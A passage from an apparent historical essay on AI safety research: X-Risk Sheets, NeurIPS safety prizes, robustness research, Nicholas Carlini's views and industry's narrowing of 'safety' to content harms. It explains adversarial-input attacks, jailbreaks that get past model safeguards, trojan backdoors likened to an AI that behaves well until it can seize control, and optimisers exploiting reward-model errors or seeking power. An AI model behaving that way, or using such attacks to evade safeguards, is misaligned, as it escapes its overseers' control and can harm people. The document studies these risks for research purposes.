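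He then explained to the newsletter's readers many of the connections to existential risk that the agenda had left out. Tools that reveal a model's hidden functions could expose a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to resist people. Better computer security would make it harder to steal and spread a dangerous model. Someone who read only the agenda could work on both problems for ordinary reasons.

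Supporters of safety work later debated this kind of gentle introduction. Hendrycks did not hide his purpose, but he explained it most fully where few of the researchers he hoped to recruit were likely to see it. If some of them did come to worry about catastrophe, the agenda itself would have done little to cause it.

### The fifteen questions

The next year, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) put existential risk in the title of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* but kept the language of engineering. They described a risk as the product of a hazard, people's exposure to it, and their vulnerability. For example, the owners of a chemical plant can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, building far from towns, or giving workers protective clothing.

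Hendrycks and Mazeika measured reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. Most machines reach a level of reliability at which the remaining risk is acceptable. They argued that no such level exists for existential risk, because humanity could not recover from even one failure. Each further nine makes that failure ten times less likely. An engineer with no interest in superintelligence could follow this reasoning. Hendrycks and Mazeika then applied it to AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

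The practical tool was the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to complete about a paper. Seven of its questions require a written answer, and eight have a box to tick.

| Questions | What the researcher considers |
|---|---|
| 1–4 (written) | How the work is meant to reduce existential risk; which dangers it affects directly; which contributing factors, such as safety culture, it affects indirectly; a future scenario in which it could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life |
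| 5–8 (boxes) | Whether the findings are fragile; whether it is implausible that a system could ever do the task much better than people; whether the approach relies heavily on human reliability; whether it comes at a high cost in capability or profit |
| 9–10 (written) | How the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities; how it might speed up capabilities or bring the danger closer |
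| 11–14 (boxes) | Whether the work advances the usual tasks or goals of capabilities research; whether people with high general ability tend to be good at the task; whether the gain in safety comes with, or from, a gain in capability |
| 15 (written) | Any other clarifications or doubts |

Questions 9 to 14 deal with a problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had not emphasised. More capable models often do better on safety tests. More accurate image classifiers, for example, tend to be better at detecting anomalies. A researcher can therefore raise a safety score by building a more capable model, even though greater capability may increase the danger. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to measure the effects of their work on both safety and capability, and to show that safety had gained more.

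They filled in a sample sheet for "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a widely used robustness paper from 2018. The paper presents a form of adversarial training in which an attacker makes the small change to each input that does most to cause a mistake, and the network trains on the altered inputs.

The sample answer to question 1 compares an advanced AI to such an attacker. If its designers give it a simplified measure of what people want, the AI may find and exploit every flaw in that measure, so a measure that resists attack would be safer to pursue. Hendrycks and Mazeika conceded that the method protects against small changes of a particular mathematical kind, which may not be the relevant kind for such a measure. Their scenario for question 4 is an AI with significant power over human lives that finds a way to score highly without doing what people want.

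They ticked the box for question 8 because adversarial training makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs and more expensive to train, which tempts companies to do without it. The loss of accuracy also helped with question 9, since it meant the method was clearly not a disguised capabilities advance. For question 10, they admitted that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models.

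Neither Hendrycks nor Mazeika had worked on the 2018 paper, and three of their five sample sheets are for other people's research. They could write a plausible account of how a paper might reduce existential risk regardless of what its authors thought about extinction. None of the 15 questions is about how likely the researcher thinks an existential catastrophe is, so someone who put the chance at 0.1% could answer them all honestly. A completed sheet is evidence that its writer understands an argument about the danger, but it is weak evidence of how worried the writer is.

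### The prizes at NeurIPS

The Center then paid researchers to write about existential risk, through a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS 2022. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They invited papers on the four areas in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (reducing hazards from the wider setting in which people use AI). They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that adequately explained how the research related to existential risk. The explanation had to engage with existing arguments for the risk or strategies for reducing it. The ML Safety Newsletter described the subject a little more broadly, as "catastrophic or existential risks".

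The Center gave researchers a reason to address existential risk by requiring the analysis to win this second prize fund, but it did not require the analysis to submit a paper. A researcher could submit work on noisy images, have it accepted, and present it without mentioning extinction.

The organisers accepted more than a hundred papers and gave ten best-paper awards, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, a blog post by AE Studio, a software company that won one of the awards. The other winners included Stuart Russell and researchers from MIT, Oxford, DeepMind and Berkeley. These awards were for research quality. It is harder to establish who won the money for risk analyses or how many of the accepted papers included one.

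The best-paper winners are weak evidence of conversion. Russell was already well known for warning about advanced AI. AE Studio is a more interesting case. Its paper showed that people with little technical skill could make a language model abandon or reveal its instructions, which is a practical security problem. The blog post mostly discusses practical harms, such as apps that produce offensive or misleading content. But it also says that the company's mission "now" includes paying close attention to existential risk from misaligned AI, and that the company might contribute to neglected ways of reducing it.

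That "now" suggests a recent change, as the first account predicts. However, AE Studio did not credit the workshop or its own experiments with the change, and an interest in existential risk could equally have been its reason for entering. The post is also an advertisement that ends by inviting clients to get in touch. To learn whether the workshop had a lasting effect, someone would have to follow the later research of everyone who submitted a paper, including those who wrote no analysis.

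### Conviction or compliance

Soon after Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced the sheets, a critic in an online discussion compared them to the safety forms that psychology students complete before running a study. The critic recalled that most students did what they had wanted to do anyway and adjusted the form to fit just before the deadline.

The critic's example was a sheet attached to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022). The critic had spent about two years building a platform for forecasts about AI before concluding that the work did not matter much for alignment. The sheet connects forecasting with existential risk in several steps: the research could lead to better decisions, which would make conflict less likely and so reduce the pressure to turn AI into a weapon. The critic thought that most AI papers could claim to reduce existential risk at this level of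 abstraction, and that if sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helped.

An employee of Hendrycks, not speaking for him, replied that researchers already make such claims in conversation with funders and colleagues, and adjust them to the listener. A sheet puts the claim in writing, where others can challenge it, and makes researchers say whether a supposed safety paper is really about capabilities. The employee would have been a little worried to see sheets at every conference, and preferred to require them only for papers that claimed to be about safety or sought safety funding.

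This is a good defence of the sheets as a way to expose weak arguments, but it doesn't make them better evidence of what researchers believe. If only people who already claim to work on safety have to complete one, the sheets will come mostly from people who had some interest in safety beforehand.

Prize money makes an analysis even harder to interpret. If 25 papers had shared the $50,000 equally, each would have received $2,000 for perhaps a day or two of extra writing about finished research. That would have been a good reason to enter, even for a doctoral student who thought the whole subject absurd. But a student who had worried about extinction for years would probably have written a better analysis, because the rules rewarded knowledge of the existing arguments. The winners may therefore have been mostly people who were already worried, and some of the losers may have written only for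 the money.

Writing an analysis could also change the writer's mind. Someone who has to describe how their research might prevent mass death may be thinking seriously about such a scenario for the first time. If a single conversation with Gates could have a lasting effect, so might a day of writing. But a robustness researcher might find that the connection between blurred photographs and human extinction is less direct than they expected, and become less concerned.

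The Center could have tested this fairly easily by asking all registrants to estimate the risk anonymously, offering the analysis prize to a random half of them, and asking everyone again a year later. A rougher test would be to check whether the same people discussed existential risk in later papers, since a discussion written with no prize on offer would be better evidence of conviction than the prize entry.

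### What the Center thought it had gained

In 2023 the Center published estimates of the benefits of its programmes. It had commissioned models that measured them in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is roughly a year of work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. The modellers estimated each participant's contribution over 60 years as follows:

role × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

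The modellers calculated a programme's benefit as the total research value from all participants with the programme, minus the total without it. They counted a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. They treated research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, because early work can shape a young field. The Center also judged each topic's "relevance", meaning how useful it was for safety compared with adversarial robustness, which was set at 1.

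In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a $50,000 competition at NeurIPS 2022, contestants had to work out which neural networks contained a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only under secret conditions. For example, a face-recognition system with a trojan might admit anyone who wears a particular pair of glasses. Hendrycks and Mazeika were interested in trojans partly because a network that contains one resembles an advanced AI that behaves well until it has a chance to take control. The modellers gave trojan research a relevance of 10 in their calculation.

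They assumed that, without the competition, the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered would spend half of their research on trojan work with a relevance of 10 and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They also assumed that the competition moved 2% of this research to trojans. If that 2% came evenly from everything the entrants were doing, it would raise the average to 0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10, or about 5.15.

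Half of the redirected research would have been on trojans anyway, so only 1% of the total changes topic. The modellers noted that this could mean a tiny shift by every entrant or a complete switch by very few. Either way, they assumed that the competition mostly selected people who already had a major interest in trojans and did little to change their research topics.

Small shifts can add up to a large benefit when a programme reaches many people cheaply and the effect lasts for years. The modellers produced these figures for the programmes and three hypothetical alternatives.

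| Programme | Cost | Benefit in quality-adjusted research years | Benefit per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| The same workshop with $75,000 less in prizes (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Prize for research on AI that avoids seeking power (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
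| A talented scientist's trojan research for one year (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The modellers assumed that preparing a paper for the workshop did not lead anyone to work on significantly more relevant topics at the time, but that entrants' later research became slightly more relevant. They thought the prizes for risk analyses had plausibly contributed to this shift, along with the usual effects of attending a workshop. They did not estimate the two separately, so the 360 years can't show what the analyses achieved.

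The figure was calculated from assumptions about how much people's research would change, so it cannot show that the workshop worked either. The modellers estimated relevance by asking practitioners what they believed participants worked on and how each programme might have affected it. They acknowledged that this was not a robust method for such an important number, and recommended that future assessments compare participants' publications before and after a programme with those of a control group. They also warned that two plausible views about the relevance of different topics could produce results that differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

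One reader who examined the code calculated that the modellers had credited the social event with about half a quality-adjusted research year per attendee, and was surprised by this. The modellers had counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee.

Even accurate figures would measure what researchers work on, not what they believe. A student who starts studying trojans to win a prize adds as much to the total as one who does so out of fear for humanity, and a professor who becomes convinced that extinction is likely but continues the same research adds nothing. This is a reasonable way to evaluate a programme if its purpose is to produce useful research.

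### SafeBench and the other prizes

Most prizes connected with the Center have not required researchers to analyse existential risk. The 2022 issue of the ML Safety Newsletter that advertised the workshop also announced $625,000 for systems that predict world events and $100,000 for systems that recognise morally ambiguous situations, and it presented both in practical terms. The forecasting prizes alone were worth more than twelve times the amount set aside for risk analyses.

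Concern about existential risk could shape a competition even if the competition's description didn't mention it. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists three awards at a 2022 computer vision conference for research on attacks that people can see or that designers did not foresee. Most robustness research had dealt with tiny changes to an image. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted broader research because a powerful AI would not make only tiny changes, but a contestant could do that research to make a better camera.

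SafeBench, a competition for new ways to measure safety, had two versions. Schellaert (2022), in *What’s Happening in AI Evaluation (Before the End of the Year)*, mentioned a version that offered up to $500,000 in prizes for ideas. The version that opened in March 2024 offered $250,000 for finished benchmarks, with three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported it, and Hendrycks was one of four judges.

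The announcement of the 2024 competition, *$250K in Prizes*, lists categories for robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. It refers entrants to separate judging criteria, but does not itself mention existential risk. The Center kept the part of the X-Risk Sheet that can be checked by experiment, by requiring entrants to distinguish clearly between safety and capabilities. At least in its public invitation, it dropped the part that asked researchers to think about human extinction.

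Practical safety problems continued to attract researchers. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 125 teams in the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition, which added a track on attacking large language models. The Center for AI Safety (2024) also reported that 120 researchers registered for the benchmark competition, and that a NeurIPS workshop on the safety of AI agents received 51 submissions and accepted 34. These figures don't show whether any of the researchers had come to worry about catastrophe.

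The Center continued to discuss extreme risks. It produced a textbook and an online course that explain why many experts fear harm to whole societies, and in 2023 it organised a public statement about the risk of extinction. But a researcher could enter its benchmark competition without having seen any of these.

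## Whether robustness researchers came to worry about catastrophe

Among safety researchers, those who study robustness are probably the most likely to have stayed indifferent to catastrophe. Some work on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs chosen to make it fail. Others do out-of-distribution research, which deals with inputs unlike the ones a model learned from. Researchers have published thousands of papers on these problems, and writing one doesn't require an opinion about extinction.

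### What the two fields study

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, used the standard demonstration of an adversarial input in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers from about 2024. An image classifier recognises a tabby cat in a photograph with 88% confidence. Someone then changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier becomes 99% confident that the picture shows guacamole.

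The alteration is easy to find because the attacker can reuse the method that trained the classifier. During training, engineers calculate how each of the classifier's internal numbers affects its error, and adjust those numbers to make the error smaller. The attacker leaves the numbers alone, calculates how each pixel affects the error, and adjusts the pixels to make the error larger. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

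L(f(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

where x is the picture, y is its correct label, f gives the classifier's answer and L measures the error. A common choice of ε is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. A perfect defence would leave the attacker no change within that limit that causes a mistake.

Out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data a model was trained on, can occur without an attacker. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to split 100% probability between those two labels, even if the picture is an X-ray of a hand. A simple detector flags any picture whose higher score is below, say, 80%. It would catch an X-ray that scores 55% for dog, but miss one that scores 95%. Hendrycks's 2019 work on anomaly detectors dealt with this problem. Other researchers want a model to keep working in unfamiliar conditions, so that it still recognises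 a cat in fog.

Both fields existed before the engineering framing. By 2004, researchers were studying how spammers get past filters. Interest in adversarial inputs grew after 2013, when a group led by Christian Szegedy found that tiny changes to images could fool neural networks that otherwise recognised them well. Carlini told the alignment researchers that people in his field had since written more than 9,000 papers and made very limited progress on the original problem. Work on unusual data also goes back a long way, because anyone who sells a product that learns from data has to deal with it. Noise and outliers were the most common of the eight types of risk in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of safety papers.

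Many robustness researchers never decided to enter AI safety. They were already working on robustness, and advocates of the engineering framing counted that work as part of safety.

### The reasons in the papers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons why researchers study defences. The group included Ian Goodfellow, who was among the first to study adversarial inputs to neural networks, and Aleksander Mądry, who led the work on adversarial training that Hendrycks and Mazeika used for a sample X-Risk Sheet.

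One reason to study robustness is security. Spammers want a filter to pass their advertisements, and malware writers want a detector to classify their software as harmless. Another is reliability in the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker who searches for failures may find it quickly, and if a strong attacker can't, chance probably won't cause a failure either. The third reason is scientific. Classifiers beat people on some tests of image recognition, yet an attacker can often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing with changes that wouldn't fool a person. Resistance to such changes is one measure of how far machines are from human ability.

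Catastrophe is not on the list. Someone who feared a rare and terrible failure could make the argument about reliability, but so could the maker of a self-driving car. Carlini and colleagues described these as the common reasons among many valid ones, so any of the nine authors could have had another.

Reliability is the main motivation for out-of-distribution research. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner wants its software to keep working, or at least to warn the doctor that the images differ from those it was trained on.

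### Attacks that nobody carries out

Many papers on adversarial inputs cited security as their motivation, but the attacks they defended against were often unrealistic. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. In the usual game, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would face that limit, but found no convincing case. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, can crop the picture as much as they like, since their viewers don't mind.

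A favourite example in these papers was a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. The wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Some defences made classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, so an attacker who submitted unaltered pictures until one was misclassified would do better against such a defence than against none.

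Later work on real systems supports the criticism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that other publications had described as real and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used the pixel-style calculation to evade software that detects intruders on a computer network.

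Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 critique, added a note defending research on the small changes. He thought it was useful basic research if it revealed something fundamental about neural networks, and that it might matter for security later. He and two colleagues had originally intended the small changes as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that its solution would also work elsewhere, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to.

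So researchers often gave security as a respectable reason for studying an intellectual puzzle, perhaps because they thought reviewers expected a practical threat. The motives stated in these papers are therefore a poor guide to what the researchers cared about, and the absence of extinction from those motives is weaker evidence than it seems that they weren't worried about it.

Researchers have since taken up the problem in language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that Carlini co-wrote, warned that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress. An attack on an image classifier succeeded if it caused a wrong label, and the attacker could change the image only within a fixed limit. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model past its safeguards, can contain any text, and researchers have no formal definition of the harmful answers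 they are meant to produce. Automated attacks on image classifiers used to beat those devised by people, but in 2025 human experts still found the best attacks on language models, so researchers could not easily measure how good a defence was. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

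Rando and colleagues recognise at least two valid reasons for the research: real security problems and scientific understanding. They mention instructions for biological weapons, and say that rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable. Schwinn and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide to existential risk to support the claim that the stakes are now higher. The citation doesn't show whether any of them expects a catastrophe, but it had at least become ordinary to mention such dangers in a robustness paper.

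### How robustness could prevent a catastrophe

The argument that robustness matters for catastrophe has two main parts. One, in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sample X-Risk Sheet, is that an AI system may act like an attacker and exploit flaws in the measure its designers use to reward it. That measure is often a reward model, which learns to predict what people would approve of.

Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one output in a million. A weak system that considers 1,000 outputs has about a 0.1% chance of encountering one of these errors. A stronger system that considers ten million will probably encounter about ten and choose one of them, because it picks the output with the highest score. The reward model is no worse, but its errors now determine what the system does. If the system also controls something important, such as a power grid or an army, the result could be a disaster. Gilmer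 and colleagues made the general point, without mentioning disaster, when they described adversarial inputs as an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

The other part concerns people who want to do harm. A company may train its model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, but a jailbreak can get around that training, and one success in many thousands of attempts could be enough to start a pandemic.

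In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gave a related reason for testing against attackers even where nobody is attacking. If someone deliberately tries to make a model deceive its users and fails, the model is unlikely to start deceiving them by chance. He said he was probably one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment. He advised choosing problems that don't require solving adversarial inputs first, because his own field had failed to do that.

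An obvious objection is that other safeguards would be enough. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* pairs each kind of attack with measures that could have reduced the risk without a more robust model. A phone with face unlock can check depth as well as the picture, and a voice assistant can tell its owner whenever it receives a command. Similar measures exist for more dangerous systems. A company can ban users who keep asking about pathogens, and people can keep checking whether a high-scoring system is doing what they want.

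How far this answers the argument depends on whether the safeguards fail together. If three safeguards each stop 99% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a million gets through, but if the same trick defeats all three, one in a hundred does. Several common safeguards are machine learning models, such as classifiers that flag dangerous requests, so they may share weaknesses with the model they protect. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences have clearly protected users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test systems that are complicated and secret.

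Someone can also accept that robustness matters for catastrophe but doubt that research on small pixel changes helps, because defences against those changes have not carried over well to other attacks. Carlini and colleagues replied that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, so the easier problem is worth solving first.

Researchers can work on robustness without worrying about catastrophe. Spammers used to misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and a group of researchers designed a filter that could handle the misspellings. They did not need to believe that spam filters, or later systems developed from them, might threaten humanity.

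### Carlini's change of mind

Carlini is the clearest example of a researcher who worked on robustness for years before coming to worry about catastrophe. He joined Google Brain in 2018 after his doctorate, and wrote many papers showing that other people's defences did not work.

Carlini recalls in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (March 2025) that he first heard a serious argument that advanced machine learning might lead to bad outcomes in 2019, at an OpenAI dinner about its language model GPT-2. He went as Google's representative, to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He still thinks he was right about GPT-2, but only because the model was too weak to hurt anyone. The people who feared its successors had the better argument. Carlini is one of the best-known researchers in adversarial robustness, which was one of the most active areas of machine learning at the time, but he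 had apparently not encountered the case for concern through that work.

Two years later he co-wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" with Hendrycks, Schulman and Steinhardt. Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) makes it unlikely that he began to worry about catastrophe then. In talks between about 2018 and 2021 he treated language models as fun toys with no practical use, and he still thought so after GPT-3 and even after Google's much larger PaLM in 2022. He could help write an agenda about robust and well-monitored systems without expecting those systems to become very powerful.

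Progress in AI changed his mind. He had been fairly sure that a model trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Language models then passed that limit and did much more, and he began to find them extremely useful in his own work. He does not credit a colleague or a result in robustness research with persuading him. This fits Gates's interviews, in which belief in general AI seemed close to a prerequisite for worry.

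Carlini addressed the March essay to his earlier self. It describes AI systems that write convincing fraudulent emails by the million, watch whole populations, make small mistakes everywhere, and replace workers. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that unemployment in the United States would pass 10% within five years if nobody intervened. He gave no figure for extinction, but argued that it was less likely than the nearer harms and would come later, because a system that could kill everyone would first have to be able to do many lesser kinds of damage. Policies against those harms could then prepare the way for policies against extinction.

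He acknowledged that this reasoning fails if AI goes from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, which he considered unlikely. It also fails if people see the nearer harms and do nothing. He recommended starting with the risks that listeners already find plausible, as supporters of the engineering framing had in 2016, but unlike them he had once been such a listener.

In October 2025 he made the same case to the people who build language models, in a keynote he published the next month as *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025). He mostly disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he described "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, as unlikely but coherent. But he told researchers not to dismiss such arguments as science fiction, since today's models would have sounded like science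 fiction five or ten years earlier. He would probably agree that a machine better than people at everything might cause existential harm.

Two or three years before the keynote, he had spent almost all his time on problems such as adversarial inputs and model theft. By November he was spending about half of it on dangers he would once have called science fiction, including AI that breaks into computers and jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. He did not work on AI that pursues harmful goals of its own, because he did not know how to do that research well.

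Carlini became concerned about catastrophic risk, in the ordinary sense that includes a man-made pandemic, after years in a practical safety field, though he thinks extinction is less likely than most of the harms he discusses. Robustness research doesn't seem to have caused the change, since he had done it for years before language models impressed him, but it may have affected what he worried about afterwards. He expects criminals to exploit AI systems and doubts that models' refusals will keep dangerous knowledge from them, partly because he has watched so many defences fail.

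New colleagues can't easily explain Carlini's views in March 2025 either, because he wrote that essay in the week between leaving Google DeepMind, which had absorbed Google Brain, and starting at Anthropic. In *Career Update* (2025), he says he left because of DeepMind's growing restrictions on publishing. He chose to spend a year at Anthropic because he thought he could influence powerful models there before their release, and because its staff seemed to share his concerns about safety. He did not expect artificial general intelligence within two or three years. He already had those safety concerns when he picked an employer that shared them, so the move was partly selection.

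He stayed longer than the year. In April 2026 Risky Business' *Feature Interview* introduced him as an Anthropic researcher who had shown the company's Opus 4.6 model finding and exploiting flaws in popular software. Five months earlier he had only predicted that models would soon find new flaws of this kind. He once argued against caution, but MATS's *Nicholas Carlini* now lists him as a mentor in its programme, which aims to reduce catastrophic risk.

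### Other robustness researchers

Few of Carlini's colleagues have described their views in this much detail, and their papers reveal little about them. Gilmer and colleagues listed about 70 papers that treated resistance to small changes as a matter of security. Goodfellow, Mądry, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, each co-wrote at least one of them. Steinhardt's paper, which appeared in 2018, was about defending classifiers, though he had been debating how to give superhuman machines the right goals for more than four years. Its inclusion on the list doesn't distinguish him from a colleague who dismissed that whole subject.

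Steinhardt, and probably Hendrycks, worried about catastrophe before they worked on robustness, as in the third account. Carlini became worried afterwards. Goodfellow is harder to place. In his notes in the 2018 paper, he recommends choosing a defence according to the conditions in which people will use the system. In one comparison, a defence was worth the loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a sensible way to choose a product, but someone who feared an irreversible failure would also ask how bad the rare mistake could be, and might want the defence at a much lower percentage. Goodfellow was writing about image classifiers, though, so the passage doesn't show what he thought about more powerful systems.

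Mądry and Kolter later took safety roles at OpenAI. In 2023 Mądry became head of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. Kolter joined the board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. Either might have accepted because he feared a catastrophe, or because the company needed someone who understood how models fail.

### Silence and indifference

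Nobody seems to have counted how often robustness papers mention catastrophic risk. The closest figure is a rough estimate in Carlini's keynote, based on a quick look through the papers at that year's conference on language models. He judged that roughly 80% of them were about making the models better and around 10% had something to do with safety, or 20% if he was very generous. The proportions were about the same in 2024. He was counting work on harms of any kind, so the share about catastrophe can't have been larger and was probably much smaller.

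A proper count of papers that mention catastrophe would still be weak evidence of what researchers believe. If 30 out of 100 robustness researchers are worried about catastrophe and mention it in one out of 20 of their papers, the subject appears in 1.5% of all the papers, assuming everyone writes the same number. If only three are worried but they mention it in half of their papers, the figure is also 1.5%, even though there are a tenth as many worried researchers.

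Such a count could have misclassified Carlini in either direction. In 2021 he co-authored a safety agenda whose lead author had existential risk in mind, but he thought that language models were toys. By March 2025 he was confident that the dangers were real, but he wrote in the essay he published that month that he had not spoken about them publicly before.

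## How far "AI safety" in industry came to mean preventing harmful content

A count of safety staff at AI companies would be as hard to interpret as a count of robustness papers, because companies use "AI safety" to mean both stopping a chatbot from insulting people and testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Some people who worry about catastrophe complain that the term has shifted from preventing extinction to preventing bad language. Company documents show that the milder meaning spread from about 2022 but never replaced the one concerned with catastrophe.

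### From accidents to unsafe answers

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces the field's early concerns to discussions of superintelligence from the mid-2000s on. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned to accidents in ordinary machine learning and treated protection against malicious people as a separate but closely related field. None of its five problems was about offensive speech. In 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors still defined their field with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". *What Is AI Safety?* cites their definition as an example of one that prioritizes catastrophe.

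Google used the word "safety" quite differently in *LaMDA*, its January 2022 report on a family of chatbot models, where it meant a score for individual answers. Paid online workers talked to the chatbot, sometimes trying to provoke it, and other workers checked each answer against a list of safety objectives. An answer counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of three workers found no violation. Google then trained the model to predict these ratings, discarded candidate answers with a low predicted safety score, and chose the best of the rest.

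LaMDA's safety objectives came from Google's published AI principles. They included avoiding harm, unjust effects on marginalised groups, misinformation, and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. *Appropriateness is all you need!* (2023) points out that LaMDA counts as safer on this measure the less likely it is to say anything biased, violent or toxic. The measure has little bearing on what a more capable system might do outside a conversation.

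OpenAI used the term more broadly in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists twelve kinds of risk as safety challenges, including false statements, hateful content, lost jobs, weapons, cyberattacks and "risky emergent behaviors" such as seeking power. But OpenAI summarized how much safer its training had made GPT-4 by measuring how the model handled disallowed content and sensitive subjects. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, and it followed company policy on sensitive subjects such as self-harm 29% more often.

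In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta listed three categories of topics for its testers to probe: crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. All three concern what a chatbot tells its users. Some academics then took their categories from the companies. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) based its safety benchmark directly on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibited, so the benchmark's 11 categories included tailored financial advice.

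### The AILuminate hazards

By 2025 much of the industry had helped write a common list of AI hazards. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit that sets standard tests for AI systems. An open working group, which included staff from Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed on the benchmark's 12 hazard categories.

The last column of the table sorts them into content harms, which come from what an answer contains or encourages; dangerous capabilities, which could help a user do damage on a very large scale; and loss of control, which would mean that a system acts against the people who run it.

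| Hazard category | What an unacceptable answer might do | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Help someone plan a kidnapping | Content |
| Sex-related crimes | Encourage sexual harassment | Content |
| Child sexual exploitation | Describe or encourage the abuse of a minor | Content |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encourage disordered eating | Content |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Help someone make nerve gas | Dangerous capability |
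| Intellectual property | Infringe someone's rights | Content |
| Defamation | Spread a damaging falsehood about a living person | Content |
| Nonviolent crimes | Help with fraud, theft or hacking | Content, except perhaps hacking |
| Hate | Demean people for sensitive personal characteristics | Content |
| Privacy | Reveal a home address or log-in details | Content |
| Specialised advice | Give medical or voting advice without a disclaimer | Content |
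| Sexual content | Contain pornography | Content |

Some of these choices are debatable, since violent crimes, for instance, include terrorism and genocide. But no category covers loss of control, partly because each test consists of one prompt and one answer, which gives a system little opportunity to escape control.

Even in the weapons category, AILuminate tests whether a model refuses to help make something like nerve gas, not whether it could explain how. The experts who tested GPT-4 on weapons, by contrast, examined what it could contribute. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research. A model that has this knowledge but is trained to refuse could get an excellent grade from AILuminate and become dangerous as soon as someone found a way around the refusals.

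Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the categories to classify hazardous content, not to assess the risk of actual harm. For medical, legal, financial and voting advice, graders check only whether the answer gives advice and includes a disclaimer, not whether it is true.

### Why companies needed this kind of safety

People ask a public chatbot about suicide and stolen credit cards from its first day, so its makers have to deal with its answers whatever they think about superintelligence. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta tool that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The researchers called the tool's six categories a "safety risk taxonomy" and said it covered potential legal and policy risks for developers.

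Technology companies already had trust-and-safety teams, whose work includes removing abusive posts. Inan and colleagues considered existing tools for moderating online content a reasonable starting point, but they built a new one partly because those tools did not distinguish a user's requests from an AI system's answers. When OpenAI recruited outside experts to test GPT-4, it approached people from industry trust and safety as well as alignment researchers. Google later moved 90% of one AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, according to Albergotti's Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024).

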